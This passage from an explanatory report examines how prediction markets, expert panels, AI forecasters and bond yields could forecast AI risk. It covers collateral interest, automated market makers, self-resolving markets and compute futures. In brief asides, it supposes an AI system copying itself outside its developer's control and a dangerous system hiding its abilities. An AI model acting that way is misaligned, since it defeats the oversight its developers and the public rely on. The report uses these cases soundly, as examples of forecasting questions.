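Rewarding pairs could even make prices less accurate elsewhere on Polymarket. Gebele and Matthes note that anyone who can earn 4% almost without risk may demand a higher return from contracts that don't qualify. If none of the eligible events is about AI, the scheme could make AI contracts less accurate. Gebele and Matthes don't yet see clear signs of this in the data.

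Both exchanges also pay interest on a position's current value, whereas the formula for the band used the original stake. In Maresca's example, a trader who buys 1,000 contracts for $500 earns interest on $250 after the price halves. In the AI example, if a frightening news story raised Yes from 15 cents to 30, a trader who had paid 85 cents for No would earn about 2.5 cents a year in interest instead of 3. The lost interest is small compared with the 15-cent fall in the contract's value.

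The valuation method matters more in thin markets. Kalshi values positions at the last traded price, which may be weeks old. Someone with 100,000 No contracts could also try to make a tiny trade at an inflated price just before the daily calculation at midnight. Raising the No price from 85 to 95 cents would earn them only about $1 a day in extra interest, but it would cut the apparent risk from 15% to 5%.

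### Shares as collateral

Interest at the bond rate doesn't satisfy traders who would otherwise own shares. An exchange could let them use shares as collateral, so they would keep earning the stock market's return while they waited. But if $1 of shares backed a contract that promised $1 in cash, and the shares fell by 30%, the exchange would have only 70 cents to pay the winner. Requiring $1.50 of shares for every dollar owed would cover a fall of up to a third, but it would lock up more of each trader's wealth.

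Alternatively, the contract could pay the winner in units of a share fund, so the exchange would always hold exactly what it owed. The price would then depend on what shares would be worth if the event happened. Suppose traders who care only about expected profit put the chance of an AI disaster at 2%, and expect shares to be worth half as much if it happens as otherwise. The contract would trade at about 1% of a unit. If the event were an AI boom that made shares worth five times as much, a 2% chance would give a price of about 9.3%. Share collateral would therefore reduce the distortion from waiting years for payment but make AI contracts harder to interpret.

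Gebele and Matthes mention another kind of interest-earning collateral, a token called True Yield Dollar that is used on the exchange TrueO. It is backed by USDC and earns its return through cryptocurrency investment strategies. If one of those strategies lost money, the collateral might no longer cover what traders were owed.

### Trading on margin

Trading on margin means depositing only part of the money that a position could lose. *Your perpetuals margin account* explains that Kalshi already allows this for perpetual futures. If Kalshi did the same for the AI contract, a trader could buy No at 85 cents with 17 cents of their own money and borrow the other 68 at 5% a year. If the trader required 10% on their own money and Kalshi paid 3.5% on the whole position, the top of the no-trade band would fall from 25.6% to 12.3%.

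This calculation assumes that traders who lose will repay their loans. When the price of Bitcoin falls gradually, an exchange can demand more money from a borrower or close the position before the deposit runs out. A contract on a sudden disaster could fall from 85 cents to nothing before the exchange had time to react.

Suppose traders held 10 million Yes-No pairs, with Yes buyers putting up 15 cents per pair and No buyers 17. If the disaster happened, the exchange would owe Yes buyers $10 million. With full collateral, it would already have that amount, but here it would have only $3.2 million, plus whatever it could recover from No buyers who had just lost their deposits. Yes buyers who expected this shortfall would pay less for the contract, so its price would understate the risk.

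## Can subsidies or faster-settling contracts supply the missing forecasts?

Even if a market pays interest on open positions, someone who wants to bet on an obscure AI danger may find nobody to trade with, and the outcome is still years away. A sponsor can solve the lack of trading partners by funding an automated market maker, the kind of program that sets prices on Manifold. Other proposals shorten the wait by settling contracts on something people will know sooner.

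### Hanson's automated market maker

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market maker that limits how much its sponsor can lose. If the program has sold *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, its cost function is

*C* = *b* · ln(*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*))

where *b* is a dollar amount that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises *C*. The price of Yes at any moment is

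*e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*))

Before anyone trades, *y* and *n* are both zero and Yes costs 50 cents. If *b* is $10,000, a trader who buys 1,000 Yes contracts pays about $512, and the price rises to 52.5 cents. With a larger *b*, the same purchase would move the price less.

The sponsor can't lose more than *b* · ln 2, or $6,931 when *b* is $10,000. To see why, suppose traders buy only No contracts and the event doesn't happen. The program owes them *n* dollars. It has collected *C* minus *b* · ln 2, because *C* was *b* · ln 2 at the start. Since *C* is always larger than *n*, the shortfall is less than *b* · ln 2.

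*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes an equivalent way to run such a market, in which traders report probabilities and the sponsor pays them for improving on the previous forecast. A trader who moves the forecast from *p* to *q* receives *b* · ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and *b* · ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)] if it doesn't, with negative amounts counting as losses.

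### What the subsidy doesn't buy

Suppose a sponsor sets *b* at $10,000 for a contract on an AI harm within four years, and the true chance is 2%. The table shows what it costs to move the price.

| Trade | Money paid | Contracts received | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy No, moving Yes from 50% to 16% | $11,394 | 16,582 | $4,856 |
| Buy No, moving Yes from 16% to 2% | $20,794 | 22,336 | $1,095 |
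| Buy Yes, moving it from 2% to 16% | $1,542 | 22,336 | −$1,095 |

The first trade earns about 9% a year, so somebody will probably make it. The second ties up about $20,800 for four years for an expected gain of about $1,100, or 1.3% a year, while the same money in bonds at 4% would earn about $3,500. A trader who needs 4% a year wouldn't buy even the first of those No contracts, because the top of their no-trade band is 16.2%. The price therefore stops at about 16%, after the sponsor has committed most of the $6,931 to a correction that required almost no expertise.

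A larger subsidy doesn't raise the annual return. If *b* were $100,000, the second trade would tie up $208,000 for an expected gain of $11,000, which is still 1.3% a year. The sponsor could make up the difference with a bonus of about $2,400, but that would amount to paying interest.

If the exchange pays 4% on the stake, the trader expects to make $1,095 more than bonds would pay, and the size of the subsidy starts to matter. Suppose the research needed to learn that the chance is 2% costs $5,000. For that research to be worthwhile, *b* has to be about $46,000, which exposes the sponsor to a loss of up to $32,000. The exchange can fund the interest by investing the collateral in bonds, at no cost to the sponsor, so the subsidy only has to pay for research and not for the time traders' money is tied up.

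As the last row of the table shows, a manipulator can raise the apparent risk from 2% to 16% for $1,542, but other traders have to put up $20,794 to push it back. A larger *b* increases both amounts by the same proportion.

### Who pays now, and who might

Exchanges already subsidise trading, but they mostly reward activity rather than accuracy. Kalshi's old volume programme paid people for trading, and Polymarket pays people who keep offers in the order book. A firm can collect Polymarket's reward by offering to buy Yes at 15 cents and sell it at 17, even if it believes the event has only a 2% chance of happening. These offers narrow the spread, but the price may still be badly wrong.

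Governments and charities have tended to fund research instead. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a study of forecasts that nobody can check. The CIA, Google, Microsoft and British intelligence analysts have tried internal markets, but only on a small scale, according to Asterisk. No funder appears to have announced a subsidy for AI-risk contracts on Kalshi or Polymarket in 2025 or 2026.

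These sums are tiny compared with what a good forecast could be worth. In the earlier example, a $1 billion precaution would fully prevent a $50 billion loss. Suppose a government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. On that basis it should buy the precaution, since the average risk is 3%. If it learned that the risk was 1%, it would instead save the $1 billion and accept an expected loss of $500 million, leaving it $500 million better off. There is a 50% chance of that case, so learning the correct figure is worth $250 million on average. A market whose price is stuck at 16% can't provide that information.

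Potential sponsors would also want different contracts. An insurer would probably ask about insured losses during the term of its policies, while a government would want to know about severe harms early enough to act. An AI developer could afford to sponsor a market on its own products, but readers would reasonably suspect it had chosen a question with a reassuring answer. Because prices are public, each sponsor can also wait for another to pay for the market.

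They may also doubt that anyone would use the forecasts. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes in Asterisk that the site has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact".

### Settling on next year's price

An exchange could list a one-year contract that pays the price of the four-year AI contract at the end of that year. If Yes on the four-year contract then costs 3 cents, Yes on the one-year contract pays 3 cents and No pays 97. Traders would wait one year for their payout instead of four, and a chain of such contracts could cover a much longer period.

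Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests contracts on a later market price for a different reason. In its example, markets forecast how much the economy will grow if each US party wins the next election. Growth would be 3 percentage points higher under the Democrats, but there is a 25% chance of an oil discovery that would both boost growth and help the Republicans win. Ordinary conditional markets would therefore show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points. If traders instead bet on those markets' prices the day before the election, when everyone knows whether there is oil, the difference is the correct 3 points.

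The same method could help estimate whether a licensing law would reduce harm from AI. Legislators are more likely to pass such a law after a frightening incident, so an ordinary conditional market might make the law look dangerous. Contracts on the market's prices just before the vote would avoid this bias, except where legislators knew something that traders didn't.

For long waits, a contract on next year's price can forecast that price accurately and still misstate the risk, because it carries over any distortion in that price. If traders believe the chance of harm is 2% and expect the market to show 2% in a year's time, the top of the no-trade band for the one-year contract is 5.8%, a big improvement on 16.2%. But if they expect lock-up to keep next year's price at 12.9%, the top of the band is 16.2% again.

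A contract that settles on another contract's price also gives people a reason to manipulate that price. This apparently happened when Polymarket listed a contract on the price of its Second Coming contract. Somebody with 50,000 Yes contracts on next year's price would make an extra $7,000 if that price were 16% instead of 2%. In the subsidised market above, they could raise it that far for $1,542. The exchange could instead settle on an average price over several months, so that a manipulator would have to keep trading against others to hold the price up.

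A contract could also settle on a forecast from another site. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, scores forecasts in a similar way. Until a market question resolves, it compares each forecast with the crowd's forecast from the previous day, then replaces that score once the outcome is known. The justification is that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as resolution approaches. That is a good reason to trust the crowd's forecast a week before an election, but a much weaker one for an AI question with ten years left.

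### Near-term indicators

Traders could instead bet on an early sign of danger, and other forecasters could estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without it. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a large developer reports by the end of 2027 that an AI system copied itself outside the company's control. Suppose forecasters think the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 is 6% if this happens and 1% if it doesn't. If the contract costs 20 cents, implying a 20% chance of such a report, the overall chance of a catastrophe is 2%.

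Only the 20 cents comes from a market that settles soon. The 6% and 1% are long-range forecasts, and a contract on either would have to stay open until 2035. The method therefore works best when people broadly agree on what an indicator means but disagree about whether it will occur.

It also depends on choosing a good indicator. If the two conditional chances were 2.2% and 1.95%, even a large move in the contract's price would barely change the overall forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments on matters such as how informative a question is. A sponsor could use those judgments to decide which contracts to fund.

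"Choice-matching" uses an indicator to set payments for the long-range forecast itself. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of methods for rewarding forecasts nobody can check, illustrates it with nuclear fusion. In an AI version, respondents would say whether they think the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is below 1%, between 1% and 10%, or higher, and would also forecast the 2027 indicator. In 2028 the sponsor would pay each respondent partly for their own accuracy on the indicator and partly for the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about 2050. Someone who considers both events unlikely would want to be grouped with people who also consider the indicator unlikely, so they have a reason to answer honestly about 2050.

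This works only if respondents believe the two opinions go together. A pessimist about 2050 might expect no early incidents, perhaps because they think a dangerous system would hide its abilities. The review describes a choice-matching experiment in Warsaw that paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their spending on reforestation. Only 54% of participants believed the two were positively related, and 25% believed they were negatively related. Choice-matching also made participants feel they understood the task less well.

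### Settling on a later trader's report

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a "self-resolving" market that can settle without anyone knowing the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and report their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The sponsor then uses the final forecast in place of the outcome.

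If the previous forecast was *p*, the trader's is *q* and the final one is *f*, the trader earns

*b* × [*f* · ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *f*) · ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

This is Hanson's payment averaged over the two outcomes, using the final forecast as the probability. Suppose *b* is $10,000 and a trader lowers the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 10% to 5%. The trader earns $242 if the final forecast is 4% and loses $356 if it is 12%.

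The market could close within weeks, so traders' money would not be locked up for long. It could also cover human extinction, because traders would be paid before any extinction occurred. No other kind of contract discussed so far solves both problems.

The idea relies on the last trader having seen more evidence than anyone before them. An honest trader doesn't know whether later evidence will raise or lower the forecast, so their current belief is their best guess of the final forecast. But they may be tempted to exaggerate. If later traders believe the exaggeration, the final forecast will be more confident, and agreeing with a confident forecast pays more than agreeing with a hesitant one. Srinivasan and colleagues deal with this by paying the last several traders a flat fee and scoring everyone else against the final forecast. By then, enough new evidence should have arrived to outweigh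 any one trader's exaggeration.

They prove that if everyone else is honest, nobody gains by lying. The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational, start with the same beliefs and receive independent pieces of evidence. Traders could also all repeat the same number whatever they believed, but they would earn nothing.

These assumptions fit AI risk poorly. Experts disagree about it partly because they start from different views, and many have read the same papers. Suppose a trader believes the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but expects later traders to say 1% whatever evidence they see. That trader will make the most money by reporting 1%, so the market would discourage dissent and produce a confident consensus.

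*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises similar concerns about shared starting beliefs. It adds that the last trader is extremely powerful and that opening the market to anyone would be difficult. If one person secretly controlled 30% of the accounts, there would be a 30% chance that the final forecast was theirs. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that a sponsor could reduce this danger by placing trusted people at the end. But the market would then be forecasting the opinion of a panel that somebody had to choose.

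*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money version in which participants share evidence in a chat. A random draw decides whether Yes or No wins, and a final price of 4% gives Yes a 4% chance. The sponsor then gives real rewards in proportion to each person's play money. Srinivasan and colleagues had considered a similar draw and rejected it because it adds luck to the payments without improving the incentives. The 2026 paper describes its argument for the design as not fully formal.

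### Experiments on predicting other forecasters

Karger and colleagues tested a related method called reciprocal scoring, in which people earn more the closer their forecasts are to another group's. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One earned rewards for predicting real outcomes, one for predicting other people's forecasts, and one had no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. The review reports that 1,284 people took part, each with ten forecasting tasks.

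However, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* explains, the participants were predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters" rather than one another's. The superforecasters had excellent records and were themselves rewarded for predicting real outcomes, so participants could reasonably assume they would be close to the truth. The experiment is good evidence that people will work hard to predict a trusted panel, but much weaker evidence about a market where anonymous traders predict each other.

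In a second study, two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues argue that the teams' ranking of the policies holds up in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so the agreement doesn't show that the teams were right.

Their paper also explains how the method could fail. Suppose three people must forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could agree on zero without any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. If everyone knows one of them will always do the careful work, the other two have to do it as well to win.

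Private knowledge is another difficulty, because a forecaster should ignore any evidence that the other team won't find. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams don't solve the problem for secrets inside an AI company, which outsiders may have no chance of finding.

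Other experiments in the review had mixed results. A 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues tested forecasts of low-probability events, which are especially relevant here. Scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts made them more accurate than giving no incentive, and worked about as well as scoring them against outcomes with the Brier score. But when Gao and colleagues (2014) had people play a simple game of this kind repeatedly, the players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. People who received a flat fee were more honest. The game made cheating unusually easy and honesty required no research, so this kind of scoring might work better for one-off forecasts.

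One experiment was designed to study long-term forecasting, but the review found its methods unconvincing. The participants' average error was larger than random guessing would have produced.

### Futures on computing power

Commercial exchanges may not need a sponsor if enough businesses want to hedge. So far, the clearest demand is to hedge the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced two futures contracts on the rental price of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips and planned to start trading them on 5 October. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month's rental of one chip.

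An AI company that plans to rent B200 chips next year can buy futures to protect itself against a price rise. If it buys at $6 an hour and the price rises to $8, each contract gains $1,460, which covers the extra rent on one chip for a month. A lender that has accepted chips as collateral faces the opposite risk and can sell futures. Both sides therefore have a reason to trade even if there are no gamblers to profit from. A company with 10,000 chips would need 120,000 contracts to cover a year, worth about $540 million at August's price of $6.17 an hour. Kalshi and Polymarket both list contracts on chip rental prices, but Armani found that neither had enough trading for hedges of institutional size.

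The CME futures can't begin trading before 2027. The CFTC extended its review in September, and CME agreed to at least 60 more days in November, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Most compute rental prices come from private agreements, and the CFTC worries that a few large suppliers could manipulate an index based on them. CME agreed to the second delay on condition that no other regulated exchange lists similar contracts in the meantime. Its chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained about the long review when Kalshi offered a similar product, as Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*.

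Some of the people and firms arguing about the index have a stake in the outcome. The trading firm DRW plans to trade the futures and backs Silicon Data, which publishes the index CME chose. The head of Compute Desk, a start-up, told the CFTC that indexes based on short-term rentals are likely to attract manipulation. The trade journalist Srinivasan (2026) reports in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* that the company has since raised $45 million, partly to develop its own price indexes.

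If the futures succeed, they will provide prices for up to three years ahead, much further than most AI event contracts. But it will be hard to infer danger from those prices. Rents could halve because companies had lost interest in training large models, or because they had twice as many chips to train them with. The first would probably delay dangerous systems, and the second would probably bring them sooner.

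Hedging demand might eventually extend to AI harms themselves. Suppose an insurer would lose $50 million in a widespread AI-run cyberattack. It could buy 50 million Yes contracts at 5 cents each for $2.5 million, but other traders would have to put up the remaining $47.5 million. Investors accept such risks for hurricanes by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay interest on the collateral plus a premium. Decades of storm records help them set that premium, but no comparable records exist for AI.

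### AI systems as traders

AI traders could make obscure contracts much cheaper to research. In the subsidised market above, $5,000 of research required a *b* of about $46,000. If an AI system could do equally good research for $50, *b* could fall to $457, and the sponsor would lose at most $317. Buterin has similarly argued that AI could extract fairly good information from markets with as little as $10 of volume.

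Early evidence on AI traders is encouraging but comes from easier questions. The Asterisk writer says his company put AI forecasters into a play-money market in January 2024 and that they outperformed most human traders, even with models that now look primitive. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared how well markets of humans, AI traders and a mix of the two predicted whether scientific findings would replicate. The mixed markets had the lowest error in sociology and political science, while human-only markets did best in psychology. Researchers can settle replication questions by repeating the study, but they have no such test for whether an AI catastrophe will happen in 2040.

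Traders still need capital even when research is cheap. An AI trader whose owner could earn 4% elsewhere has the same no-trade band as a human with the same belief, so it would also leave the price at 16%. A very small *b* also makes the price easy to distort. With *b* at $457, anyone could raise the apparent risk from 2% to 16% for about $70, and AI traders would have to keep money available to reverse it.

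AI traders also need someone to trade with. If a hundred of them run on the same model and read the same news, they may all conclude that the chance is 2%, and none will take the other side. Their agreement would be weak evidence, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. In a self-resolving market, which relies on each trader bringing independent evidence, a hundred copies of one model might add little more than one copy would.

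A sponsor could avoid the capital problem by giving AI traders play money, which they couldn't invest elsewhere. But the sponsor could also skip the market and average forecasts from several different models.

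## Do other methods forecast AI risk better?

Besides event markets, expert panels, free forecasting websites and AI systems produce estimates of AI risk, and some economists look for expectations about AI in bond yields. None of these sources has a track record on AI questions that took ten years to settle. On questions that settled within a few years, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

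### Experts and superforecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some participants were specialists in these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to settle. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

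| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants weren't always cautious about technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

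Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

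The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-run questions and their views on long-run dangers, so we can't settle a disagreement about extinction by siding with whoever scored better.

### The continuing expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June on the sort of disaster that event markets handle badly, one in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panelists gave separate estimates for slow AI progress, where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

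| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Combining the columns requires a forecast of how fast AI will progress. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, the risk by 2100 would be 4%. With the chances reversed, it would be 8%. Someone who doubts the panel's forecasts of AI progress can substitute their own and still use its estimates of the risk at each pace.

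The same survey asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a chance of about 31% by 2035. A commercial exchange could list this question because winners would survive to collect their payouts, but a transport accident could meet the 50-death threshold while providing little evidence about the risk of losing control of AI.

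In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A vote lets the institute settle a question that has no official answer, but panelists are then partly predicting one another's opinions.

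Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe why the institute had to correct an earlier result. It had asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to choose rapid progress, without giving it a 20% chance.

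### Who underestimated AI?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, also scored his own forecasts, which were more bullish than most on the first two measures below.

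| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

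Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes, and a trader could easily go wrong in the same ways. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, a similar advance from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

These results are fewer independent tests than they seem, because the same improvement in AI models affects all of them. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or output by now. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

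Some forecasters also expected progress to be faster than it was. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes how AI might become superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can handle with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the internal data better reflect what AI can do in the world, forecasters who badly underestimated benchmark scores may have been less wrong about danger than those errors suggest.

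### Forecasting without real money

Metaculus and Manifold don't depend on trading fees, so they can host questions about AI in the 2040s. Users compete for points and a public ranking on Metaculus and for play money on Manifold, but they have to wait until 2040 to be rewarded for an excellent forecast about that year. People who want recognition sooner have a reason to spend their time on short tournaments such as the season-long Metaculus Cup.

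The sites' most-watched AI questions mostly have distant deadlines, so the sites' record on settled questions is weak evidence of how accurate those forecasts are. Crowd forecasts do well on ordinary questions. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that forecasts on 3,175 settled questions from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and a fourth site had a Brier score of 0.077. But about half the market questions in this data had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, so many were already close to settled.

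Small crowds are also a problem. Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades on Manifold that were still affecting prices two months later. Metaculus users can't buy a higher probability, but a group of them could agree to enter misleading forecasts.

Question wording matters as much on free sites as on commercial ones. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at how Metaculus forecasts changed when companies released major AI models. After some releases, the expected date of AGI moved later on one question, even though forecasts on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, suggested on average that the same releases were good news for AI progress.

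### How good are AI forecasters?

AI systems can forecast obscure questions cheaply, without needing traders. By July 2026, the best of them had roughly caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which tests forecasters on new questions each round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half the questions come from forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. The generated questions suit systems that can quickly look up past figures.

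However, the human forecasts date from July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the superforecasters' score comes from a single session. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

A separate Metaculus contest, which uses fresh human forecasts, had much the same result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did worse than the top ten, losing by 12 points. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, according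 to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those systems.

On questions from forecasting sites, much of AI systems' accuracy comes from the crowd's forecasts. ForecastBench shows each forecaster the site's current price or probability. Dominus compared the AI systems' forecasts with this number, using a scale where always answering 50% scores about 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

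| Forecaster | Score in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close, and the superforecasters had seen the price too.

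Without the market price, ForecastBench's own models did barely better than guessing. The best outside systems can also search for information, so they would probably do better. A government can't assume that a system will forecast AI catastrophe as well as it forecasts questions with an informative market price, because the price for AI catastrophe may be missing or badly distorted.

The tests also cover short periods. FutureEval runs for a season. Superforecasters answered 90 questions from forecasting sites in July 2024, and 57 of them had settled and counted towards their score by August 2026. The questions that take longest to settle are therefore the least likely to appear in the results.

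AI progress may be unusually hard for these systems to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls it "a forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. He adds that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election. A government choosing between AI policies would depend heavily on conditional forecasts, though newer systems are probably better at them.

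### Do interest rates reveal fear of AI?

Bond markets involve far more money than any event market, and some bonds mature decades from now. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that expecting either extinction or explosive economic growth should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be much richer have less reason to because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

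A simplified version of the argument is

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + *h*

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary preference for spending sooner, *g* is expected yearly growth in consumption, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people become richer. If γ is 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by 2 points, as does a 2% yearly chance of extinction. Uncertainty has the opposite effect, since people who are unsure how well off they will be may save more as a precaution.

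This method avoids two of the main problems with event contracts. Bonds pay interest, so their holders don't give up the ordinary return. People who fear extinction can also act on that fear by saving less and spending more now, so they don't need to collect a payout afterwards.

But expectations of either a boom or a catastrophe could raise the rate, and a small risk would barely change it. If the catastrophe to which the LEAP experts give a 5% chance by 2050 would kill everyone, the risk would be about 0.2% a year and would raise interest rates by only about 0.2 percentage points. A 50% chance of extinction by 2040 would add nearly 5 points, which would be easy to notice. Ordinary rates are therefore some evidence that most investors don't share the most pessimistic views, but we can't use them to tell whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

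Andrews and Farboodi looked for changes in US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected AGI sooner. The pattern didn't depend on any one, two or three releases, and comparisons with other dates suggested that chance was unlikely to explain it.

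In the simplest model, this means that an average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an economy so rich that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) presented an earlier version of the study as evidence that investors do not believe in transformative AI. The 2026 revision concludes that investors may take it seriously, because releases move the prices of bonds not directly connected with AI.

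It would be odd if faster AI progress made people expect less growth, and economists have proposed other explanations for lower yields. AI might mainly enrich shareholders, leaving holders of safe bonds worse off and keener to save. Wealthy people might also put much of their gains into safe assets. Either would lower yields even if investors expected the whole economy to grow faster.

Kung and Paron's explanation, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth makes US government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. In their calculations, an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion. Investors who expect AI to succeed would therefore accept a lower yield.

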